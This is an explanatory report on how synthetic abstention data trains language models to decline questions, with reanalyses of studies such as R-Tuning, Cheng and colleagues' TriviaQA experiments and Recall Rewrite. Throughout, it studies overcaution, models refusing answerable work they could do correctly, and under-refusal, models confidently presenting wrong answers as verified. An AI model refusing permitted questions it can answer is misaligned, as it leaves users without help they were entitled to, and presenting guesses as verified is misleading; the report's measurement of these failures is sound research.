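# Over-refusal and under-refusal in language models trained on synthetic "I don't know" data

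## What are over-refusal and under-refusal, and what is synthetic abstention data?

A large language model will answer nearly any question, including questions it can't answer reliably. It can instead abstain, which means declining to answer, usually with some form of "I don't know". Developers teach models to abstain by training them on examples of refusals. Natural examples are scarce, so developers create synthetic ones.

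The training can go wrong in two ways. Over-refusal means declining a question the model could have answered correctly. Under-refusal means answering a question the model should have declined, usually incorrectly. Counting only wrong answers does not detect over-refusal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors but would be useless.

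### One question, ten attempts

Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give the number if it knew. In ten independent trials, the model answered "2" or "3", but the word has one D. A model's pass rate on a question is the share of repeated attempts it gets right, which here was zero.

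Middling pass rates are harder to interpret. If a model correctly names the capital of a small province in seven attempts out of ten, its pass rate is 0.7, and whether it "knows" the capital is a matter of convention. Researchers therefore choose a cut-off and treat questions with pass rates above it as known to that model and those below it as unknown. For example, *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that keep reasoning about puzzles beyond their ability, counts a question as solvable for a model if it gets more than half of its sampled attempts right. "Known" here covers skill as well as memory.

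A pass rate describes one model at one point in time, and further training can change it. It is also an estimate. A model whose true chance of success is 0.4 will get six or more out of ten attempts right about one time in six, which puts it on the wrong side of a 0.5 cut-off by luck.

Crossing what the model could do with what it did gives four outcomes:

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
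| Could have answered correctly (known question) | Appropriate answer | Over-refusal |
| Could not (unknown or unanswerable question) | Under-refusal | Appropriate refusal |

Guan and colleagues use the same grid but call over-refusal "over-conservative" and under-refusal "over-confidence". They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on Countdown puzzles, in which the solver must combine a set of numbers into a target by basic arithmetic. Under-refusals made up 20% of the outcomes and over-refusals 3.4%. As the puzzles got harder, the share of unsolvable ones that the model refused fell from 100% to 30%, while the share of solvable ones that it refused rose from zero to 10%. So a model can get worse on both errors at once.

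Over-refusal is harder to observe than under-refusal because when a model refuses, evaluators can't see the answer it would have given. They have to measure the pass rate another way, such as by testing the version of the model from before refusal training or by requiring the model to answer.

### Reasons to decline

Models sometimes refuse for reasons other than ignorance. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, groups the reasons for refusing by whether they concern the model's knowledge, the query or human values.

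A model may lack the knowledge or skill to answer a question. The survey's example is "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?", which has an answer (he was a German director), but he is too obscure for many models. Other questions are unanswerable for anyone because information is missing, a premise is false or no answer exists. For example, "What causes the symptoms?" does not specify the symptoms, and nobody can yet name the fastest form of transport in 2050. A request may also be harmful, as when someone asks how to exploit another person. Wen and colleagues group such requests under human values, along with questions that treat the model as a person, such as whether it can promise to keep a secret.

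Their definition of abstention covers all of this. Formally, a system scores each case from 0 to 1 on answerability, the model's confidence and agreement with human values. The system declines outright if any score is zero, and the designer decides how to combine the scores in intermediate cases. But refusing harmful requests has its own datasets and its own form of excess caution, such as when a model won't explain how to kill a frozen computer process. This report uses "abstention" more narrowly, to mean declining because the model cannot answer reliably, whether the problem lies in the model or in the question.

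Every model should decline an unanswerable question, however capable it is. An unknown question is one that a particular model doesn't know the answer to, so the right response changes when that model improves. This distinction affects what counts as over-refusal. The survey's scoring scheme uses a human label for whether the model should abstain, and one of its scores is the share of questions the model declines among those it should answer. If the label records only whether a question has an answer, a model that declines an answerable question it would have got wrong is scored as over-cautious, even though the refusal is correct when judged by the model's pass rate.

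### Why developers manufacture refusals

A model can learn to decline only from examples of declining, and models produce very few of these on their own. Guan and colleagues gave Countdown puzzles of rising difficulty to five open-weight models, from the small Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V3.2. Without special instructions, the models almost never refused, and only DeepSeek-V3.2 showed any self-doubt, in under 1% of cases. Even when explicitly encouraged to admit ignorance, the models still made more than 80% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles. (A later results table has Qwen3-8B refusing 13.9% of Countdown puzzles before any further training, presumably under a prompt that invites refusal, so the near-zero rate depends on the set-up.) Guan and colleagues attribute the lack of refusals to developers tuning these models to be helpful, which puts refusals far outside what the models normally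 produce.

Kalai and colleagues trace models' wrong answers to both pretraining and benchmarks. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the resulting model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training could in principle teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty, so developers who tune their models to do well on such benchmarks end up with models that guess.

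So developers write the refusals themselves or have a program write them, which produces synthetic abstention data. There are two kinds, which differ in what justifies the refusal.

A hindsight refusal is a refusal that replaces a model's answer in the training data after a checker finds that answer wrong. In the simplest form, the refusal is just "I don't know". Wen and colleagues describe a dataset that Yang and colleagues built this way in 2023.

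Guan and colleagues use a more elaborate method inside reinforcement learning. In one of their puzzles, the model must make 151 from the numbers 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. One solution is (65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68). Before training, the model searched at length and then printed an expression that equals 155, under a heading that labeled it verified and final. To turn such a failure into a hindsight refusal, the researchers keep the reasoning, cut the final answer and insert "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem. Here is how far I got:". The model then adds a short summary of what it tried.

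A constructed unanswerable question is an answerable question that someone has deliberately made unanswerable and paired with a refusal. For example, if the price is deleted from "Anna buys four tickets at £6 each; what does she pay?", the only good response is to say that the price is missing. Reading comprehension datasets used the same method before ChatGPT. In SQuAD2, a dataset from 2018, one question asks who moved to Hollywood in 2004, but the passage mentions only a move to Holyrood, in Edinburgh. MuSiQue (2022), a set of questions that need several steps of lookup, makes questions unanswerable by removing the paragraphs that support one of the steps.

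If the deletion of Anna's ticket price worked, no model can answer the question. A hindsight refusal shows only that one attempt failed. The puzzle with target 151 has a solution, and the same model might solve it on the next attempt. At a pass rate of 0.7, three attempts in ten fail, so a recipe that relabels every failure will produce refusals for a question the model can usually answer.

### Where "hindsight" comes from

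The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for what it does. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to train robot arms with a reward that registered only success or failure. Early in training nearly every attempt fails, so the program has almost nothing to learn from. They illustrate their solution with a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The shot would have gone in had the net stood further to the right, so a program can store it as a successful shot at that other spot. On a toy task, flipping bits one at a time to match a target pattern, a standard algorithm could handle patterns of up to 13 bits without hindsight replay and up to 50 with it.

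Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to text in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*. When a model's output did not fit the instruction, they rewrote the instruction to fit the output and trained on the new pair. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applies the same technique to language models that act as agents, browsing websites or calling other software. For example, an agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one slightly above the price cap has failed its task, but it has done a sound comparison for a customer with a higher cap.

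Each of these methods keeps the attempt and changes the goal to one that the attempt achieved. A hindsight refusal instead keeps the question and changes the answer, which makes the new label much harder to verify. Ding can ask two other models whether a run satisfies the rewritten request, and he used that check and a filter for badly flawed runs to reduce the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. The only equivalent check for "I cannot solve this" is to put the question to the model many more times.

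### How the training works

All the methods below come after pretraining; Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention during pretraining itself.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written responses to questions by adjusting its parameters to make those responses more probable. When the data mix ordinary answers to known questions with refusals for unknown ones, the method is called refusal-aware instruction tuning. According to the survey, this training makes models abstain more, though some groups found that it also increased the number of mistaken refusals.

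Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, with one marked as better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The pair can rank the right answer above a refusal for a known question, and a refusal above the wrong answer for an unknown one. Plain imitation never shows the model a refusal marked as worse, so DPO can discourage over-refusal more directly. Wen and colleagues cite two groups that used it for this purpose, but warn that preference data that favour abstaining can cause over-refusal again.

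In reinforcement learning the model produces its own responses, and a reward function scores them. A three-way reward distinguishes right answers, refusals and wrong answers, for example with +1, 0 and −1. Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at one question, and each attempt receives an "advantage", which measures it against the rest of the group:

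advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, one is a refusal and five are wrong, the mean reward is −0.375. The refusal's reward is above the mean, so the model becomes more inclined to refuse this question. If six are right, one is a refusal and one is wrong, the mean is +0.625 and the refusal falls below it. The model then becomes less inclined to refuse, without anyone having to label either question as known or unknown.

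In practice, if none of the eight attempts is a refusal, GRPO has no refusal to reinforce, and models tuned to be helpful will produce many such groups. Guan and colleagues address this by adding hindsight refusals to the batch. Another remedy is to start by training the model to imitate examples of abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does this with supervised fine-tuning of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before 100 steps of GRPO.

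### Break-even confidence

How sure should a model be before it answers? That depends on what a mistake costs, and the arithmetic is short. Let a right answer earn R, a refusal A and a wrong answer W, with R greater than W, and let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. The pass rate is an estimate of p. Answering then has the expected value

pR + (1 − p)W = W + p(R − W),

while refusing earns A for certain. Answering is the better choice when W + p(R − W) > A, that is, when

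p > (A − W) / (R − W).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence, the chance of being right at which answering and refusing have the same expected value. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, it is (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5. With +1, 0 and −3, it is (0 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.75. Under the usual benchmark scoring of +1, 0 and 0, it is zero, so guessing has a higher expected value than refusing whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues criticize benchmarks for this reason. Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the break-even confidence, because it depends only on the ratio.

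*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for the case where a right answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −λ. The break-even confidence is then λ/(1 + λ). A developer who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set the penalty λ at t/(1 − t), which is 9 for a confidence of 0.9. Developers can also adjust the reward for refusing. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which is unrelated to Guan's paper of the same main title, gives abstention a fixed reward above 0 and at most 1, and uses it to control how often the model abstains. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the break-even confidence equals that reward.

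He and colleagues caution that the formula holds for an ideal policy, which follows the rule exactly and has access to the true probability that its answer is right. A trained model may meet neither condition.

Even for an ideal model, what counts as "appropriate" in the table of outcomes depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a right one. For example, refusing a question with a pass rate of 0.6 is over-refusal in a pub quiz where a wrong answer might lose as many points as a right one earns. If the question is about a drug dose, and a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, refusing is correct and answering is under-refusal.

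## Does fine-tuning on hindsight refusals make a model refuse what it knows?

Supervised fine-tuning on hindsight refusals makes models refuse questions they can answer. How many they refuse depends partly on which questions the developer relabels, and that selection varies widely among the main recipes.

### One attempt per question

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest rule for sorting training questions. The model answers each question once, and the question counts as certain if the answer is correct and uncertain otherwise. The main version of the method adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to the correct answer in every training example, which teaches the model to say whether it is sure but not to refuse. Only a variant, R-Tuning-R, trains on hindsight refusals, replacing the answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 ways of saying that the answer is unknown.

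To test whether the skill carries over to new subjects, the researchers trained three small models on half the domains in a dataset and tested them on both halves. One dataset was ParaRel, which contains short factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. After R-Tuning-R, LLaMA-7B answered 44% of the questions in familiar domains, with 86% of those answers correct, and 28% in unseen domains, with 70% correct. The original model answered every question and was right 38% of the time in familiar domains and 34% in unseen ones.

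A model's accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer can rise simply because it refuses all but the easiest ones. But the paper also reports the original model's accuracy on the questions the trained model answered, which is enough to calculate the over-refusal rate. In familiar domains, the trained model answered 44% of the questions, and the original model got 72% of those right. Multiplying the two gives 32%, the share of all questions that the original got right and the trained model still answered. The original got 38% of all questions right, so the trained model refused 16% of the questions the original had got right. In unseen domains, the corresponding shares were 18% and 34%, so it refused 49%. The over-refusal rates for the 3B and 13B models were 12% and 17% in familiar domains, and 37% and 40% in unseen ones.

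These figures come from one attempt per question, so some of the original right answers were lucky. Luck matters most on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The original LLaMA-7B scored 27% there in familiar subjects, barely better than guessing. R-Tuning-R made it refuse 85% of the questions it had got right, but it had probably guessed on most of those and should have declined them. LLaMA-13B, which started at 41%, refused 43% of the questions it had originally got right in familiar subjects and 37% in unfamiliar ones, so over-refusal was no worse in unfamiliar subjects on this test.

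Zhang, Diao and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that transfers between tasks. They trained the main version on five datasets together, and it outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on an unseen sixth. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. This measure depends only on that ranking, so it doesn't show whether the model refuses questions it could answer. They also tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal. After R-Tuning-R, LLaMA-7B refused at least 97% of each set, while the original model refused 2% to 17% even when told that it could. These tests included no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

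A later paper, *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026), reported less favourable results for R-Tuning on a TriviaQA-based benchmark that includes answerable and unanswerable questions. R-Tuning came within 1.1 points of ordinary fine-tuning on all four reported scores, while the paper's own method, RETAIN, scored 14 to 24 points higher than R-Tuning.

### Ten attempts per question

The most detailed evidence comes from Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They tested Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and automatically checked whether each one contained the reference answer. In earlier work, this kind of check agreed with human judges about 90% of the time.

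A question counted as known only if all ten of the model's answers were right. For known questions, the training target was one of those answers. For all others, it was a fixed sentence saying that the question was "beyond the scope of my knowledge". This cut-off is strict, since a question with nine right answers out of ten counted as unknown. Even if the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, it has only a 60% chance of getting all ten answers right.

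By this standard, the model knew the answers to 45.05% of the 11,313 test questions. Before it was fine-tuned on refusals, it hardly ever refused.

Cheng and colleagues compared six ways of getting it to refuse:

- **Prompting:** They told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained the model to imitate the targets described above.
- **DPO:** They fine-tuned a model on half of the data, sampled its responses to the other half and used them to build preference pairs.
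- **Best-of-n:** They used such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. At test time it picked the best of ten sampled responses.
- **PPO:** They trained the model by reinforcement learning, with the same reward model supplying the reward. (PPO stands for proximal policy optimization.)
- **Hindsight instruction relabelling:** They built a separate dataset for each of ten cut-offs and trained on all of them together, plus a set made up entirely of refusals. Each question opened with a stated confidence level that corresponded to its cut-off. The idea comes from *The Wisdom of Hindsight*, which rewrote instructions to fit a model's outputs.

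All the training used TriviaQA, but Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on two other sources. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries, and only 24.65% of the 3,610 questions used were labeled known for Llama-2-7b-chat. ALCUNA's questions are about invented entities, so the model should refuse all of them. The table gives percentages of all the questions in each test. "Correct refusals" are refusals of questions labeled unknown, and "sum" is correct refusals plus right answers.

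| Method | TriviaQA: right answers | TriviaQA: correct refusals | TriviaQA: sum | Natural Questions: right answers | Natural Questions: correct refusals | Natural Questions: sum | ALCUNA: correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 | 91.67 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 | 98.01 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 | 98.08 |
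| Best-of-n | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 | 98.32 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 | 92.66 |
| Hindsight instruction relabelling | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 15.40 | 56.90 | 72.30 | 98.96 |

Cheng and colleagues' main result is the "truthful rate", the combined rate of right answers and correct refusals, although it gives both the same credit. Every kind of training achieved a higher truthful rate than prompting on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but plain fine-tuning left the model with fewer right answers than prompting did.

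### How many known questions did the model refuse?

Cheng and colleagues list over-refusals separately for the fine-tuned models; the table doesn't show them directly. In the TriviaQA test, 45.05% of the questions were known, meaning the model had answered them correctly ten times out of ten before fine-tuning. Known questions that the fine-tuned model refused made up 19.24% of the test, so it refused 19.24 / 45.05, or 43%, of the known questions. It refused 46.19 / 54.95, or 84%, of the unknown ones.

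The model refused 65% of all questions but only 43% of those it had answered correctly ten times out of ten before fine-tuning. Random refusals would have produced a rate of about 65% in both cases, so the model had clearly learned something about its own knowledge. Still, 43% is a high refusal rate for questions it had answered so reliably. Lucky guesses can't explain much of it, because a model rarely guesses right ten times in a row. Some of the refused questions may involve facts that fine-tuning disturbed, since the labels describe the model before training.

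Using another model's mistakes made over-refusal much worse. Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b-chat on refusals written for questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct or Baichuan2-7B-chat had failed:

| Model whose failures became refusals | Unknown questions refused | Known questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 84% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92% | 61% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 97% | 81% |

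These percentages are comparable only if the test labels stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues describe replacing just the training sets, and the results are consistent with that. With Baichuan's labels, the trained model refused known questions making up 36.37% of the test and unknown questions making up 53.07%, and it answered the remaining 10.56%. The known share of the test must therefore be between 36.37% and 46.93%, a range that includes Llama's 45.05%.

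Cheng and colleagues conclude that refusal data must be specific to the model. Their experiment supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of mismatched labels, because the borrowed datasets also contained more refusals. Training on more refusals would probably make a model refuse more often even if every label matched its own knowledge. Separating the two effects would require a borrowed dataset with the same share of refusals as Llama's own.

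Larger models over-refused less. Their test labels differed because they knew more, so the known-question rate can't be calculated in the same way. A rough substitute is over-refusals as a share of right answers and over-refusals combined, which was 40% for the 7B model, 34% for the 13B and 16% for the 70B. The 70B result also depended on when the researchers stopped training. The version with the lowest validation loss, which is the usual choice, wrongly refused many known questions, so they used the version from the end of training.

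### Why 45.05% is not the model's original accuracy

Later work often cites this experiment, sometimes incorrectly. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, write that fine-tuning reduced accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57% and on Natural Questions from 24.65% to 15.93%. They call the effect over-refusal and attribute it to conflicts in the training data.

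The first number in each pair is the share of questions that the original model got right in all ten samples, and the second is the fine-tuned model's share of right answers. These are different quantities. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and gets each of the others right six times out of ten. Its known share is 50%, but its average accuracy is 80%. The two are easy to confuse because Cheng and colleagues put 45.05 at the top of the column of right answers in their results table and call it an upper bound.

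The 45.05 points of known questions are not a true upper bound on the fine-tuned model's right answers. Its right answers (28.57 points) and its refusals of known questions (19.24 points) add up to 47.81 points, which is 2.76 more than the known questions account for. At least 2.76 points of its right answers must therefore have come from questions labeled unknown.

The 16.48-point drop from 45.05 to 28.57 understates both the over-refusals and the total loss of right answers. Over-refusals came to 19.24 points by Cheng and colleagues' own labels. The total loss must also have been more than 16.48 points, because the original model's accuracy included questions that it got right only some of the time. Part of that loss was intentional, since under the strict cut-off, the model was supposed to refuse those questions.

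The misreading doesn't undermine the basic finding. By 2025, when an overlapping team published the follow-up *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues), over-refusal was one of the two problems that a refusal-aware method was expected to solve. *GRAIT* cites Cheng and colleagues and one other earlier study as evidence of over-refusal.

### What preference training recovers

DPO's preference pairs mark a refusal as the worse response when the model knows the answer. On TriviaQA, training on these pairs recovered many of the correct answers lost to fine-tuning. Compared with fine-tuning, DPO raised correct answers by 10.7 points and reduced correct refusals by 7.6, a net gain of about 3 points. Best-of-n had a slightly larger net gain of about 4 points.

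Some of the new right answers may have come from questions labeled unknown. The strict cut-off put many questions that the model usually gets right into that group, and a model that refuses less often will answer more of them. Cheng and colleagues don't tabulate refusals of known questions for the preference methods, so there is no exact figure for the reduction in over-refusal.

On Natural Questions, by contrast, both methods lost more correct refusals than they gained right answers. DPO gained 5.0 points of right answers and lost 8.4 points of correct refusals, so its sum fell by 3.4. PPO gained 7.2 and lost 11.9. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to preference training, which they say encourages the model to answer more questions. Answering more helps less when the model knows only a quarter of the answers than when it knows nearly half. If the model had learned to better distinguish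 what it knows from what it doesn't, its sum should have risen on both tests.

The DPO model also sometimes failed to reproduce the fixed refusal sentence accurately, which affected its scores because the evaluation recognised refusals by looking for that sentence. Adding a small amount of ordinary imitation to the training raised the model's sum on TriviaQA from 66.14 to 77.89.

The cut-off gives developers another way to shift the balance. When Cheng and colleagues lowered it, fewer training questions received refusals, and the fine-tuned model gave more right answers and fewer correct refusals. Raising it had the opposite effect. Changing the cut-off normally requires retraining, but with hindsight instruction relabelling the user can instead state a confidence level, from 0.1 for very cautious answers to 1.0 for bold ones. The results in the table use the cautious setting, which explains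 why this method has the most correct refusals and the fewest right answers on TriviaQA.

### Refusals only for consistent errors

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a different approach, which Meta used for its next generation of models. The developers took a snippet of text from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. They then sampled several answers from Llama 3 and used the same model to judge them. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which the developers added to the training data. They wanted the model to "know what it knows" rather than learn new facts.

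This rule relabels far fewer questions than the others. The table shows the chance that a question receives a refusal under each rule, assuming ten independent attempts in the last two columns. (Meta's paper doesn't tie its recipe to that number.)

| True pass rate | Refusal if a single attempt is wrong | Refusal if any of ten attempts is wrong | Refusal if all ten attempts are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
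| 0.9 | 10% | 65% | under 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 97% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 70% | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |

The second column shows R-Tuning's rule, and the third shows Cheng and colleagues'. A rule like Meta's almost never produces a refusal for a question the model can usually answer. But it also produces none for most questions with a pass rate of 0.3, so a model trained this way may keep guessing at them.

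Cleaner labels may not be enough to prevent over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues' training data paired every question the model had answered correctly in all ten attempts with a right answer, yet the trained model refused 43% of such questions in the test. Meta's account of its recipe gives no refusal rates, so it doesn't show whether Llama 3 had the same problem.

### Fine-tuning only on what the model already knows

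More recent work also examines the training data other than the refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain many facts that the model never learned, and imitating them may teach it to guess. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested Recall Rewrite, a method that removes such facts. They applied it to 3,467 questions and human-written responses from the OpenAssistant dataset, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, on the result.

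An assistant model, gpt-5-mini, split each response into separate claims and wrote five questions to test each claim that required knowledge. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions had an answer that supported it and at most two had an answer that contradicted it. About 79% of the claims counted as known. The assistant model then rewrote each response without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

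This produced 302 refusals, about 9% of the training set. In one case, a user asked which song some lyrics came from. The human response correctly named "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model named a U2 song in all ten of its answers, so a refusal replaced the human response.

Becker and colleagues asked the model fine-tuned on hindsight refusals for short biographies of 500 people, and it refused 252 times, compared with 4 times for a model trained on the original responses. On WildHalu, a set of 500 varied and often obscure topics, it refused 55 times, compared with 2 for the other model.

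The researchers checked whether these refusals were justified by looking at what the ordinary model had written about the same subjects. Fewer than 40% of its claims were true for 224 of the 252 refused biographies, and at least 70% were true for only one. So nearly all of these refusals avoided a bad answer. On WildHalu, 31 of the 55 refusals were for topics where the ordinary model was mostly wrong, but 8 were for topics where it was mostly right. One of those 8 topics was Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots. All 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were correct.

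Becker and colleagues also used UnknownBench, which contains three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions have false premises in FalseQA, concern invented concepts in NEC, and have some nouns replaced with invented words in RefuNQ. They report precision (P), the share of refusals that were for unanswerable questions, and recall (R), the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. Since each set had equal numbers of both kinds, the share of answerable questions refused is R(1 − P) / P.

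| Test set | Unanswerable questions refused: ordinary training | Unanswerable questions refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused: ordinary training | Answerable questions refused: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| NEC | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled refusals of answerable questions in all three sets. On FalseQA, this increase was larger than the increase in justified refusals. A small model won't know the answers to all the answerable questions, so these percentages overstate over-refusal.

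Becker and colleagues then varied the share of known claims in the training answers, while keeping the number of refusals at 302 and the number of ordinary answers at 1,777. The trained model refused 214 of the 500 biographies when all the knowledge-dependent claims in the answers were known, compared with 13 when half were known and 4 when none were. So the same number of refusals can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the ordinary answers in the training data. This is probably because answers full of unfamiliar facts teach the model to guess, which counteracts the refusals. However, the answers with no known claims also contained fewer claims overall, and the researchers tested only one model on one dataset.

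The number of refusals in the training data also matters. With the usual filter, cutting it from 302 to 100 reduced the number of biographies the model refused from 252 to 66.

Some of the 302 refusals were unwarranted. In 114 cases the filter had removed at most a quarter of the knowledge-dependent claims, and in 7 it had removed none. One of those 7 was a logic puzzle that asked whether a user who had eaten no food today had eaten any pizza, given that all pizzas are food. The assistant model replaced the correct "No" with a statement that it had insufficient information. Refusals were also unusually common for programming questions, where the assistant model could discard working code because of a single doubtful claim. The trained model was also overcautious on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions such as length limits. It refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests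 for creative writing.

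## Why does labelling failures as refusals spill over onto answerable questions?

Fine-tuning data with hindsight refusals pairs each question with an answer or a refusal but doesn't include the model's pass rates. The model has to learn from these pairs whether to answer or refuse a new question. Over-refusal can then have three causes: some known questions are paired with refusals by mistake, the model can't tell some known questions from unknown ones, and the training set may contain more refusals than the real mix of questions would justify. The derivations for these causes are original to this report and use only elementary probability.

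### Refusals attached to known questions

Suppose a model gets a question right with probability p on each independent attempt. The developer samples n attempts and writes a refusal unless at least m of them are right. The chance that the question receives a refusal is the binomial probability of fewer than m successes:

P(refusal) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, m − 1.

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that the question gets a refusal label is 1 − p with a single attempt and 1 − pⁿ if all n attempts have to be right. At a pass rate of 0.9, that chance is 10% under R-Tuning's one-attempt rule and 65% under Cheng and colleagues' ten-out-of-ten rule. It falls below 0.02% if five right answers out of ten are enough.

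Most of the lenient rule's mistakes are near its cut-off. It assigns refusals to 5% of questions with a pass rate of 0.7 and 17% of those with a pass rate of 0.6. The opposite mistake also occurs, as the rule keeps the answer for 37% of questions with a pass rate of 0.4.

The share of refusals that fall on known questions depends on how pass rates are distributed. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 25% of the refusals under the one-attempt rule would fall on questions that the model gets right more than half the time, compared with 45% under the ten-out-of-ten rule and 9% under the five-out-of-ten rule.

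### What a model learns from mixed labels

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target response. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and let q be the share of them that carry refusals in the training data. The model has to give every question in the group the same probability of refusal, r. The part of the average loss that depends on r is

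L(r) = −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r).

Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a group apart, so it refuses each one with the same probability r. If a share q of the group's training labels are refusals, the average cross-entropy loss on the choice between refusing and answering is −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r). The slope of this loss with respect to r, −q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r), is zero when r = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model refuses each question in the group with probability q, including the questions it would always get right.

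How often the model refuses depends on how it picks its words. If it samples, it refuses a fraction q of the time. If it always takes the most probable response (greedy decoding), it refuses every question in the group once q passes one half. It may do so at a lower q if several candidate answers split the remaining probability.

Random labelling errors are less harmful than they look when they affect only a minority of similar questions. Consider a group of questions that the model answers correctly 90% of the time. The one-attempt rule, which labels a question as a refusal if a single sampled answer is wrong, mislabels about 10% of the group, and a model trained on those labels still answers every question under greedy decoding. The ten-out-of-ten rule requires ten correct answers out of ten, so it labels about 65% of the group as refusals, and the trained model then refuses every question.

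Perfect labels don't prevent the problem either. The derivation would explain why Cheng and colleagues' model still refused 43% of its known questions if many of those questions look to the model like ones that were labelled with refusals.

### Too many refusals in the mix

Developers often choose the ratio of answers to refusals themselves. Suppose an unknown question is w times as likely as a known one to enter the training set. A group in which a share q of the questions is really unknown then appears in training with a refusal share of

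q′ = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

If known and unknown questions are equally common but the developer trains the model on four refusals for every answer, w is 4. The model then treats a question with a 30% chance of being unknown as if the chance were 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.7), or 63%, so greedy decoding produces a refusal.

Greedy decoding refuses whenever q exceeds 1/(1 + w), which is 20% here. When each question is labelled from a single attempt, its chance of being labelled known equals the model's chance of getting it right, so this model answers only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. A reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −4 for a wrong answer gives the same threshold. A developer who picks a one-to-four ratio therefore in effect sets that penalty for wrong answers, perhaps unintentionally.

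Zhu and colleagues used this ratio in their 2024 study of over-refusal. One of their models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave the correct option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Randomly drawing 4,000 refusals from those questions and 1,000 answers from the rest makes w about 6.9, so a fully trained model should refuse any question with more than a 13% chance of being unknown.

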